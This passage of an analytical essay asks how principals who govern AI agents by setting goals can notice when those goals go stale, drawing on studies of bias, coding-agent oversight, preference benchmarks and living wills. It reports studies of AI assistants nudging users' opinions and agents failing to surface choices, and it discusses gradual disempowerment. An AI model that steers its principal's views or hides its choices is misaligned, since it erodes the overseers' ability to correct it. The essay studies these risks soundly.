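Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, tested the idea in seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. One case was the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one person in front of a runaway trolley would save five others. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people has a 5/6 chance of surviving if the one is pushed and a 1/6 chance otherwise. People who first reasoned this way were more likely to favour saving the greater number. They also made more utilitarian choices about a medical dilemma,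 a policy for self-driving cars and a real donation. Huang and colleagues report that neither probabilistic reasoning alone nor ordinary perspective-taking explained the results.

A later study is closer to the hospital case. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, surveyed 414 people and then another 1,276 about who should get scarce ventilators. Older participants normally opposed giving priority to younger patients, but supported it after considering what they would want if they did not know their own age.

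Someone who thinks it wrong to push a person off a bridge will not regard all of these changes as improvements. The participants also still faced particular dilemmas and knew how many people would live or die. The veil hid only which of those people they would be, so the experiments do not show that people judge better without concrete decisions. They support removing names from the theatre lists, but not withholding the lists from the director.

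The veil also wouldn't determine how she should weigh the patients' interests. If she imagines an equal chance of being any of the 75 patients, she has a 60/75 chance of needing a cataract operation and a 15/75 chance of needing a spinal one. Her expected relief is 0.8 from the cataract list and 0.2*w* from the spinal list. The spinal list is therefore better if *w* is above 4, as before, and she still has to decide what *w* is.

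Rules fixed in advance have a stronger advantage when people put pressure on whoever decides. If a donor wants a relative treated early, the director can refuse by pointing to the rule instead of arguing about the relative's case. If she makes exceptions for people who complain, more people will complain. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued more generally in 1977 that a government that sets economic policy by always doing what looks best at the time can get worse results than one that keeps to a rule, because people anticipate its decisions.

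A dispute over lung transplants in the United States shows that rules can also leave out something important. In 2013, the national rules gave adults and teenagers priority over children under 12 for lungs from adult donors. The parents of Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old in Philadelphia, campaigned against the rule and sued. A federal judge ordered an exception, and she received adult lungs. Critics objected that patients without publicity had the same need. But the organisation that runs the transplant system also created a way for doctors to request exceptions for other young children. One vivid case put officials under the kind of pressure that rules should resist, but it also made them reconsider whether the rule was right.

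The director can get some of both advantages by learning from one set of cases and applying the new rule only to later ones. Legislatures do something similar when they apply new criminal laws only to future acts. If the files persuade her to add a three-month limit for patients in severe pain, she could apply it from next month, to patients whose files she has not read. However, the patients whose files led her to add the limit would not benefit from it.

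### AI suggestions and opinions

An AI agent can influence its principal more directly, by offering arguments and wording. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey moved in the same direction. In research with 2,582 participants, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on other political issues. Warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence.

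This is compatible with the holiday experiment, in which a computer's choices had no effect, because that computer picked destinations at random and gave no reasons. A writing assistant supplies reasons, which people put into their own text when they accept its suggestions. A theatre list with a persuasive explanation may therefore influence the hospital director more than a list alone.

People may be especially open to advice that appeals to their own values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. One chatbot recommended the decision that the person's values seemed to favour and based its reasons on those values. Another recommended the same decision for other reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the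 opposite decision, for example telling someone devoted to their family to take a promotion because the money would help their children. Participants picked this third chatbot 40% of the time, more often than either of the other two. They may have wanted to hear another side, and the study did not test whether the advice changed their minds. They were more cautious about letting a chatbot act for them, with 38% wanting none of the three, compared with 12% when choosing one to consult.

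In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) studied twelve people in the UK who each helped build an agent to represent them. They answered a survey about their lives and values, and a language model turned each person's answers into a description for an agent to follow. In an interview of about an hour, each participant corrected the description and compared the agent's answers about household energy with their own. If the answers differed too much, the description was revised. Ten of the twelve later strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

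On new questions, however, the match between agents and people ranged from full agreement to almost complete disagreement about whether to support a proposal. The agents were more alike than the people were, and never gave a neutral answer. Whenever agents and people disagreed about slowing electric-car charging at times of low renewable generation, the agent was in favour and the person was against. No participant could have noticed these patterns, since each saw only their own agent. Fell calls co-design an "overtrust engine" because people had watched their agent improve on a few questions and had no way to see where it would fail.

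The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that helping to design the agents caused the high trust. Fell also warns against treating the participants' later answers as their true preferences, because most had no settled views on the subject. Some changed their minds during the interview. One had opposed automated control of appliances but decided, after reading the agent's answer, that they really objected to control by someone else, which looks like learning. Another wanted energy discounts to depend on when people used power, partly so that they would not watch television all day. The agent pointed out how hard this could be for struggling households, and the participant said it had captured "everything that I would want". This participant may also have learned something, or may have preferred the agent's answer because it made them look more generous.

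### Influence on abstract goals

Someone who avoids concrete cases is still influenced by whoever worded her goal. A software company might suggest "reduce the average wait" as the default, or a board member might propose "reduce the number of people waiting". The second wording favours the cataract list, which takes four times as many people off the waiting list. "Reduce suffering" would at least prompt her to consider pain. Even the veil of ignorance is a way of framing a question.

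A badly framed goal can also do more harm than a misleading case, because the agent applies the goal to every list, while a vivid file affects one decision unless the director turns it into a rule. But the board can easily read and challenge a short goal, whereas few people will check which files an AI system showed her each week. Setting goals away from individual cases therefore replaces the influence of those cases with the influence of how the goal is framed, and any test of her revised goal should also apply to her original one.

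### Tests for separating learning from manipulation

The director's three-month limit deserves more trust if a different order or selection of cases leads to the same limit. Suppose she read the spinal files first. She can't forget them, but her deputy could start with the cataract files, which might include a driver who has lost his job and a woman who has fallen twice. If the director and her deputy independently propose a limit for severe pain, it probably doesn't depend on the order. The system could still have chosen files that would lead any reader to the same conclusion, so someone else should draw some of them at random.

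She should also consider the rule described another way. "Nobody in severe pain waits longer than three months" mentions only the people who benefit. In a week when two spinal patients are about to reach the limit, the same rule means eight people wait longer for cataract operations. If she accepts the rule under the first description but rejects it under the second, she has reacted with sympathy but has not yet made the tradeoff.

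A delay would expose preferences that served only the decision at hand, like those that Simon and colleagues saw fade within a week. Passing this test proves less than failing it, since the false political attitudes in Lund also lasted a week, especially among people who had argued for them. The director should therefore answer again before rereading her earlier reasons. If waiting a month would leave patients in pain, she could adopt the limit immediately and have it expire on a set date unless she renews it.

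The remaining test is whether she would keep the limit if she knew how she came to want it. In 1991, the philosopher John Christman proposed a similar condition for autonomy, that a person would not have resisted the development of a desire if she had paid attention to the process. In the hospital, someone would tell the director how typical the files were, who selected them, and what the system's developers rewarded it for. She might learn that she had seen the three worst cases out of forty. That should change her mind if she had assumed the cases were typical, but not if she wanted the limit to protect the worst cases.

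Knowing about a bias does not fully protect people from it, as the failed warnings about biased writing assistants show. It can also lead them to overcorrect. In a study by Small and colleagues, people who were told about the identifiable victim effect gave less to the identified child but no more to the people described by statistics. A dated record of the director's earlier answers would also help, because it would keep the system from misreporting what she had said, even by accident.

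A goal can fail these tests without anyone having tried to influence the director. If she is constructing her preference as she goes, it may depend on the order of the files. Part of a goal can also pass when the rest fails. Suppose she proposes a limit of three months and her deputy, who started with the cataract files, proposes five. A month later, both still want a limit, even though they know how the files were selected. They have good reason to keep the limit but little reason to trust either number. To choose a number, they could ask the surgeons how long a patient can wait before the damage to the spine becomes permanent.

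## How goals go stale when decisions go unseen

A principal can run those tests only on cases that somebody has read. If she governs by goals, she reads few cases or none, and her goals can fail in three ways that need different remedies.

### Gaps, outdated goals and locked goals

The hospital director's instruction does not say how to weigh a spinal patient against a cataract patient, so the system has to decide and may never tell her that it did. This is a *silently filled gap*. The instruction was incomplete from the start, and nothing has changed since she gave it.

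An *outdated goal* is one that used to be right. Suppose the director thinks one spinal operation is worth three cataract operations and tells the system to put cataracts first. Sixty theatre hours fit either 60 cataract operations, worth 60, or 15 spinal operations, worth 45, so the instruction is correct. Then the surgeons adopt a technique that cuts a spinal operation from four hours to two. The same 60 hours now fit 30 spinal operations, worth 90, so her instruction produces the worse list every week even though her values haven't changed. Her values could also change while the theatres stay the same. If her father spends a year waiting for back surgery and she comes to think a spinal operation is worth five cataract operations, the original list of 15 spinal operations is worth 75, more than the cataract list's 60.

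If she had told the system that a spinal operation is worth three cataract operations, rather than to put cataracts first, it could have switched lists when the new technique arrived, though it would still have had no information about her father.

With a *locked goal*, the director knows what she wants but cannot get it. The hospital may have signed a five-year contract that fixes the scheduling rule, other systems may depend on that rule to plan beds and staff, and the people who used to draw up the lists may have left.

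| Failure | What the director lacks | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Silently filled gap | Knowledge that the system made a choice | A question before the choice, or a report after it |
| Outdated goal | A reason to reopen an old instruction | News of what has changed |
| Locked goal | The power to change the instruction | Contracts, staff and software that allow changes |

Seeing more decisions could help with gaps and outdated goals. A director who never looks at decisions may not try to change a rule until it is too late, though looking would not make a locked rule changeable.

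Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments could become locked into old goals because their AI systems would keep pursuing the values people held when they built them, even as moral views changed. By the time people objected, their institutions would have lost the expertise and standing to contest the systems' decisions, which would be one route to gradual disempowerment. Sahoo supports this with a numerical simulation, which shows what follows from its assumptions but not whether any government is heading that way.

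### How few decisions one person can see

Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 AI agents and each makes 100 choices, for a total of 100,000. A manager who reads 50 of them sees 0.05%. At three minutes per choice, reading those 50 takes her two and a half hours. Reading all 100,000 would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years.

Seeing only a small percentage of decisions is not always a problem. If every agent counts patients and ignores pain, the manager can see this from one list. In a delegation chain, a single choice near the top may determine thousands of others, so seeing that choice is more useful than seeing many at the bottom. A small sample is less useful when conflicts are rare and varied, since 50 random choices would probably miss a conflict that arises once in every thousand.

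She would need to look less if agents told her about the gaps they found. *ACCORD* (2026) tests how well agents deal with preferences that users have not stated or have not yet formed. The agents shop online or book travel for a simulated user, played by a language model following a script. The user already holds some of the scripted preferences, such as a shoe size, and reveals them if the agent asks. Others are "triggered" preferences, which the user forms only when the agent brings up a particular feature, so general questions do not reveal them. In one example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates wants them after hearing about a shoe that has them.

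In the shopping tasks, the five models scored between 0.71 and 0.84 out of 1 on firm requirements the user had not mentioned, but only between 0.09 and 0.30 on triggered preferences. They also communicated little with the user. With ordinary prompting, DeepSeek-V3.2 sent no message in at least half of the purchases it completed. Prompting the models to check at each step whether they were unsure of the user's preferences did not reliably help.

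The low scores come from only about 35 triggered preferences across 100 shopping scenarios, and the models tested, which include GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest. In the travel tasks, where triggered preferences were more common, scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.66. The script also contained every preference from the beginning, so the test cannot show how real people form them. But the test illustrates a problem for premise 4. A real runner who never heard about the plates would probably be content with ordinary shoes and have no reason to complain.

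### Learning through an assistant

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model a person who is still learning what she likes while a machine acts for her. A *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines, is a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between options whose average payoffs she does not know. Here the payoff stands for how much the person likes the result. Each round has three steps:

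1. The person asks for an option, based on which options she has received so far and how much each one paid.
2. The assistant picks an option, which may be a different one. It knows what she has asked for and what it has picked, but not the payoffs.
3. The person sees which option the assistant picked and what it paid.

The assistant therefore controls the choices but can learn about the payoffs only from her requests. Chan and colleagues measure the pair's performance by its *regret*, the sum of μ\* − μ(*t*) over all rounds, where μ\* is the average payoff of the best option and μ(*t*) is that of the option picked in round *t*. They call the pair *consistent* if the regret per round approaches zero in the long run.

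Assisting someone who already knows what she likes is fairly easy, even if she sometimes asks for the wrong thing. If the assistant picks whatever she has asked for most often, it will make only a limited number of mistakes. Proposition 4 states that the same rule can fail permanently if the person is a *greedy learner*, who always asks for the option with the best average so far. The proof shows that, with positive probability, the person and the assistant both settle on the worse option and never leave it.

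Suppose a familiar option always yields 0.5, while a new option yields 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.7. A person asks for the new option first. With probability 0.3 it yields 0, which becomes her average for it, so she asks for the familiar option in round 2. The assistant follows her most frequent request, or the latest one if there is a tie. Each option now has one request, so it picks the familiar one. She sees no more results from the new option and never asks for it again, so the pair loses an average of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in every later round. This happens to at least 30% of such learners, so the average loss across all of them is at least 0.06 a round.

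This learner can get stuck even without an assistant. If she asks for the new option whenever the two averages are equal, she gives up on it as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. On her own, she eventually does so with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. The assistant fails to help because it treats her early requests as if she already knew what she liked.

An assistant that keeps exploring can fix this problem. Under Proposition 2, the assistant always has a strategy that makes the pair consistent if the person asks most often for the option with the best average so far, even if she sometimes asks for others. The assistant reserves some rounds for trying each option and otherwise picks whatever she has asked for most. The trials never stop, so her averages approach the true ones and she comes to ask mostly for the best option. The trials also take up a shrinking share of the rounds,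 so the average loss per round from them approaches zero.

In the example, the assistant could try the new option in every round whose number is a perfect square. By round 10,000, it would have used 100 rounds on trials, or 1%. If the first trial fails and the second succeeds, the rounds go like this:

| Round | She asks for | Assistant picks | Payoff | Her average for the new option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
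| 1 | New | New | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Familiar | Familiar | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Familiar | Familiar | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Familiar | New (trial) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | New | Familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | New | New | 1 or 0 | 0.67 or 0.33 |

In round 5 the familiar option still leads by three requests to two, so the assistant picks it again. In round 6 the requests are tied, so the assistant follows the latest one.

Chan and colleagues also ran simulations with four options and 50 rounds. Assistants trained for the right type of learner improved results for all four types of imperfect learner tested. Assistants that assumed the person already knew her preferences did worse than no assistant for every type of learner but one. In a version where the assistant could either act or let the person act, the trained assistant first tried the options evenly so that the person could learn about them, then watched what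 she chose and acted on it.

The simulated people followed simple rules that real people may not follow. Each round also had no effect on the next, whereas in a hospital, a patient who waits another month may become harder to treat.

### When the principal does not see the result

In the model, the person sees the result of every round, including trials she did not ask for. When she governs by goals, she no longer sees every result, so the cases below extend the model beyond what Chan and colleagues analysed.

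If she does not see what happened in round 4, her average for the new option stays at 0, and she keeps asking for the familiar one. The assistant cannot tell that the trial succeeded, because it learns about payoffs only through her requests. If she never sees the results of any trials, the pair loses 0.2 in every other round, just as it did when the assistant never explored.

If she sees a random 0.05% of the results, she sees one trial in 2,000 on average. With trials on the perfect squares, the 2,000th falls in round 4,000,000. The pair is still consistent in theory, since enough results reach her eventually, but four million weeks is far longer than any director will serve. Showing her the result of every trial and hiding the ordinary rounds would work much better and take little of her time. As long as the ordinary rounds all go to the familiar option, whose payoff she already knows,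 she would learn as fast as if she saw everything.

The assistant could instead measure the results itself, for example by asking patients about their pain. This would help if the assistant already knew how much the director cares about pain compared with the number of patients treated. Otherwise, it would know what had happened but not how much she would have liked it.

Even a principal who sees everything may not tell the assistant much. Chan and colleagues proved that a principal and assistant can do well together only if her requests carry enough information about which option is best. A person who learns badly alone can still be easy to help. When each payoff is either 1 or 0, someone who repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure never settles on the best one by herself. But the assistant can infer every payoff from her requests, and so can do as well as the best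 possible learner. A principal who approves everything gives the assistant no such information, because her approvals look the same whatever she has learned.

### How closely people look

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, premise 3 is only partly true of them, because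 they still watch the agent even though they no longer approve each action.

Few interruptions seem to involve a change of goal. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 5% they changed the requirements partway through a task. If that 5% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to change requirements about once in 220 turns. Users probably revise their goals more often than that, since they can also change their minds while reading finished work and put the change in their next instruction. The data come from one company's product, and a Claude model classified the reasons for interrupting.

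Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of its plans. Most requests are probably for routine commands, so the 97% does not show that users are careless. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic checks the default for new sessions on several of its subscriptions, so people will probably see even fewer requests.

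The two rates affect how much an agent can learn from the answers. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and only when both answers are equally likely. When people say yes 97% of the time, an answer carries at most 0.19 bits. When they reject 39% of plans, it carries up to 0.96 bits, about five times as much. Plans are also more likely than single commands to involve a tradeoff the user cares about.

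Many developers who review code carefully still approve some of an agent's actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or opening sensitive files, without close inspection. Among the other developers, 67% did, which was not a significant difference. Overall, 69% agreed that reviewing code line by line could not keep up with the agents, and only 20% said they logged or audited what the agents did.

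The developers said they intervened mainly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). These answers suggest that many developers were acting on a goal they already had. The amount of freedom they gave their agents varied much more by developer than by kind of work, so two managers with the same system might see very different shares of its decisions. The survey relied on volunteers who described their own behavior.

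In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand work they have delegated. They had 54 computer science students build a web game based on tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group did the task faster and more accurately, but understood their own code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

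Within the agent group, the seven students who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, and the six who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. These groups are small, and the first had also scored higher on a quiz at the start. Even the first group understood less than the average chatbot user, which suggests that reviewing decisions teaches people less than making them, at least about how a program works. The result provides little evidence about whether people find out what they want, because Balepur and colleagues gave every student a fixed list of requirements. Still, a principal who doesn't understand how her system works may find it harder to see which other aims it could serve.

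### Whether agents notice that a preference has changed

A principal would not need to check an agent's decisions so often if the agent could tell when her preferences had changed. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) first measured how often real people's preferences change. They followed 160 people for 13 weeks. About every two weeks, each participant described a new experience planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again afterwards. After 17.5% of the experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

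That figure includes any changes that would have happened without the experience, and many of the preferences concerned everyday matters such as food and daily routines. Still, these people's preferences changed without their seeing an agent decide anything, which counts against the strong claim that people learn what they want only by seeing concrete decisions. The figure also suggests that some instructions could go out of date within weeks.

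To test AI models, Li and colleagues generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Sometimes a user mentions a life event that has changed a preference, without saying what they now prefer. For example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. The model must then pick the most suitable of five replies, one of which fits the old preference.

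All 25 models in the main test did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When they were wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly. Both effects are small. Scores were low overall (the best model answered 52.8% of the questions correctly), partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations.

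A smaller test with two newer models is more informative. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra scored 27% on 200 questions and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58%. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. Human annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, without that sentence, and a majority of three picked the intended new preference on 87% of 60 questions. However, they chose from a list of preferences rather than full replies.

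The director could fix an outdated goal with one sentence if she knew her view had changed and remembered the old instruction was still in force. A weekly list would remind her of the instruction, but a monthly report of average waits might not.

Other benchmarks have begun to test the same ability. *BeliefShift* (2026) criticises existing evaluations for assuming that whatever a user once said stays true indefinitely. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) gives agents histories in which users gain, modify and drop preferences, often showing this through their actions instead of stating it. *CAPTURE* (2026) uses 480 synthetic users to separate sudden, gradual and recurring changes from preferences that depend on the setting. The distinction matters because an agent can also update too readily. If the director asks for extra cataract operations during one holiday week, she has not necessarily changed her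 general goal.

Even careful readers can find it hard to tell when a preference changed. *CAPTURE*'s three annotators had an agreement score of 0.70 on this, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In replayed conversations, the benchmark counts only the user's statements, not the assistant's, as evidence of a preference. A similar rule in the hospital would stop the system from treating its own guess about pain as something the director had said.

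### Results, complaints, arguments and news

Ministers and hospital boards governed by setting goals long before AI, and they changed those goals in response to election results, angry letters, arguments with colleagues and newspaper stories. Premise 4 is that sources like these cannot make up for the decisions a principal no longer sees. It is true only where all of them fail to do so.

Results don't help a principal reconsider her goals when she measures the wrong thing or has nothing to compare the results with. The person in the example receives 0.5 every round from the familiar option, and she can't learn from those payoffs that she could be getting 0.7. The director is in a similar position if her reports show only that the average wait is falling. Figures from a hospital that performs more spinal operations might make her reconsider, if both hospitals record how much pain their patients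 are in.

Complaints work well when people can see both what they got and what they should have got, as when a shopper receives the wrong size. The fifteen spinal patients know that they are waiting, but not that the system put sixty cataract operations ahead of them. They can complain that the wait is too long, but cataract patients say the same. Nobody complains about the tradeoff because nobody outside the system knows about it. The patients in the most pain may also be the least able to campaign.

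Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that people need the ability and standing to ask who benefits from a decision, what it assumes and what can be done about it, as well as a formal right to complain. Similarly, the right to refuse an automated service means little if those who refuse get slower or worse treatment.

People can find a gap in a goal through argument, before any case arises. A surgeon could tell the director, without showing her a list, that waiting times ignore pain, and she might change the goal the same day. This works for conflicts that someone can foresee and explain, but it requires people who know the work well enough to raise them. Yao worries about losing such people, and wants institutions to preserve, among other capacities, *end-setting*, the ability to state and revise goals. This includes noticing when a measure has replaced the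 purpose it was supposed to serve. Yao argues that people keep such abilities by using them, and that every successful delegation can remove a chance to use them while the work still looks good. The argument is conceptual and deliberately assumes an AI that carries out its tasks perfectly, and Yao offers no measurements of the loss.

News is a good source of outside facts, such as a new surgical technique, so it can correct goals that changes in the world have made outdated. It is less useful for ordinary decisions that cause small losses every week. The campaign for Sarah Murnaghan's lung transplant led officials to reconsider a national rule, but a reporter is unlikely to write about a theatre list that is slightly worse than it could have been.

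Apart from results, these sources usually depend on someone closer to the decisions than the principal. In a hospital where people draw up the lists, a clerk who postpones fifteen patients in severe pain may mention it to a surgeon, who may tell the director, so that she learns of the conflict without reading the lists. If AI agents replace the clerk and the director's deputy, nobody passes the message on unless the agents do. Premise 4 is therefore weakest where staff still handle individual cases and strongest in long delegation chains with no human between the goal and the patient.

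Agents can take over some of the clerk's role. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code stops on its own, the most common reason (35%) is to offer the user a choice between approaches. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. But an agent that does this is showing its principal a concrete decision, so she is no longer governing purely by goals. The agent also has to notice the gap in its instructions first, and the agents in *ACCORD* often missed preferences that the user would have formed if the agent had mentioned the right feature.

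None of these studies shows that goals stop changing over the long term. The longest one on people's preferences, by Li and colleagues, lasted 13 weeks and did not involve delegation. Balepur and colleagues tested students over about two hours and leave long-term effects to future research. Anthropic's data cover several months but record what users approved and interrupted, not how their aims developed. Direct evidence would require a study that follows principals for a year or more, shows some of them individual decisions and others only results, and records each change to their instructions and the reason for it.

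Such a study would also have to determine why a goal hasn't changed. If the director gives the same instruction for two years, she may have been right from the beginning, or she may have stopped learning, like the players who stopped buying unfamiliar fruit. To find out, the researchers could show her a list she has never tried and see whether she still wants to keep the instruction.

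## Living wills as instructions given before the decision is faced

A *living will* is a document in which a person says which treatments they would want if they became too ill to decide. Someone else then applies it, usually when the person can no longer revise it. This is similar to instructing an AI agent. Nobody has yet followed people and their AI agents for years, but medical researchers have studied living wills for decades.

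The person who decides for an incapacitated patient is the *surrogate*. Some patients appoint one, and most American states otherwise tell doctors to turn to relatives in a fixed order. Surrogates must use *substituted judgement*, which means making the decision the patient would have made (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). The patient is therefore a principal who set goals before facing the decision, and the surrogate is an agent who tries to follow them.

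### How long the wishes last

People's answers about imagined illnesses often stay the same over time, which we would have little reason to expect if they learned what they wanted only by facing decisions, as the strong claim holds. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that asked people such questions more than once. Of the 24 articles with usable figures, 17 reported that more than 70% of preferences were stable. Seriously ill people were generally more consistent than older adults without serious illnesses. People who had done *advance care planning* (thinking and talking about future treatment with relatives and doctors, whether or not they write anything down) were also generally more consistent. Wishes to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive one.

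A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion from 25 later studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of those studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed their mind even once as unstable, so patients were more likely to be counted as unstable the more often researchers asked. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of changing her answer between one interview and the next. After two interviews, 10% of such patients will have changed at least once. After seven, the most in any of the studies, 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, will have done so. *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* (Jabbarian, Maciejewski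 and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in 104 patients. After one month, 81% still gave the same answer about whether they preferred life-prolonging or comfort care, but only 68% did so throughout a follow-up of up to three months.

A living will works if it matches the patient's wishes on the day it is used, even if she changed her mind and changed it back in the meantime. Most people's answers seem to stay the same from one interview to the next, which counts against the strong claim. But most of these people had never faced the decision, so they may have been repeating an untested guess, like the players who stopped trying new fruits.

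People also changed their minds for different reasons. In one study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, heart patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards wanting aggressive treatment. In another, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to start putting quality of life ahead of its length. A well-informed agent could allow for a mistaken prognosis, because it is an error of fact, but it is harder to say what an agent should do about hopelessness. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) followed 85 people in Granada for 18 months and found that the death of a relative affected people's answers, although 86% did not change their preferences.

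People may hold broad goals more consistently when those goals do not force a choice. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, at least 80% of frail older people were consistent about the importance of goals such as comfort and independence, but only 61% were consistent about extending life. Most rated nearly every other goal as important throughout, which they could do without giving anything up. Living longer is the goal most likely to conflict with the others. The hospital director could likewise endorse both "shorter waits" and "quality" for years without deciding what to do when they conflict.

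### What people learn from illness

People who change their minds after an experience have not always learned something about what they want. *Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004), an attack on living wills, describes a study of 18 women in a natural childbirth class. Their preferences were fairly steady before labour, but shifted towards avoiding pain once active labour began. After the birth, they shifted back towards avoiding anaesthesia next time. The women knew by then what labour was like, so inexperience does not explain their return to the earlier view. In another study, patients' desire for life-sustaining treatment fell after a stay in hospital and had almost returned to its earlier level three to six months later.

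The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that instructions people give while competent should govern their care even if they later develop dementia and seem content with something else. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should attend to the patient's present interests. Both accept that preferences change, so evidence of change cannot settle which preference an agent should follow.

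Disability provides better evidence for the weak claim, because people who become disabled often value their lives more than they had expected. In 1978, David Sackett and George Torrance asked people how many years of full health would be worth as much as a longer period on dialysis. On average, the public valued ten years on dialysis as much as about four healthy years, while dialysis patients valued them as much as five to six. The two groups were different people, however, and patients who found dialysis unbearable may have stopped treatment or died before anyone could ask them.

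What patients learn from living with a condition may not last. Dylan Smith and colleagues reported in 2006 that former colostomy patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. The former patients may have misremembered it. Illness also does not make people accept every disability. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most seriously ill patients considered incontinence, or needing a breathing tube to live, at least as bad as death.

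The disabled people in these comparisons learned from living with a condition, which is different from seeing or making a decision about it. The director will not live with the results of her theatre lists, and at best she can ask the patients. A doctor can also tell a healthy person who is writing a living will about the general finding, though the person may not believe it applies to them.

### How well surrogates predict patients' wishes

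In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said what they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and the surrogates separately guessed their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did better on questions about the patient's current health (79%) than on questions about dementia (58%), according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned.

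High accuracy can also be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 96% of surrogates correctly guessed whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have done slightly better. Researchers correct for this with kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance. Chance alone would have produced 95.1% agreement here, so kappa was (0.96 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18 out of 1. An AI system could likewise get most of the director's choices right by handling the easy ones and still fail whenever her values conflict.

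Surrogates often substitute their own wishes for the patient's. *Research Advance Directives* cites a study by Marks and Arkes in which 62.5% of surrogates made judgements that reflected what they wanted for the patient rather than what the patient wanted.

In 2001, Peter Ditto and colleagues tested whether living wills help surrogates predict which treatments a patient would want. They randomly assigned 401 older patients and their surrogates to five groups. In four groups, the patient completed a living will and the surrogate read it before guessing, while the fifth group had no living will. Some of the living wills covered particular illnesses and treatments, and others covered general values. Half of the pairs in the four groups also discussed what the patient had written. Fagerlin and Schneider report that surrogates without a living will were right about 70% of the time, and that neither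 reading one nor discussing it improved accuracy.

Most of those surrogates were spouses or children who had known the patient for decades, so they may have had little left to learn. In a separate study, emergency doctors who had never met the patients did predict better with a living will than without one. An AI agent that knows nothing else about its principal may be more like those doctors. Some research suggests that conversation also helps. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, although the researchers had not assigned them to do so. *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* was a randomised trial of 58 pairs of patients and surrogates in Portugal. Agreement rose on 8 of 12 questions after a discussion and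 on 3 of 12 without one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The case against living wills

Fagerlin and Schneider argue that living wills can work only if five conditions hold, and that none of them does:

1. *People must have one.* About 18% of Americans did.
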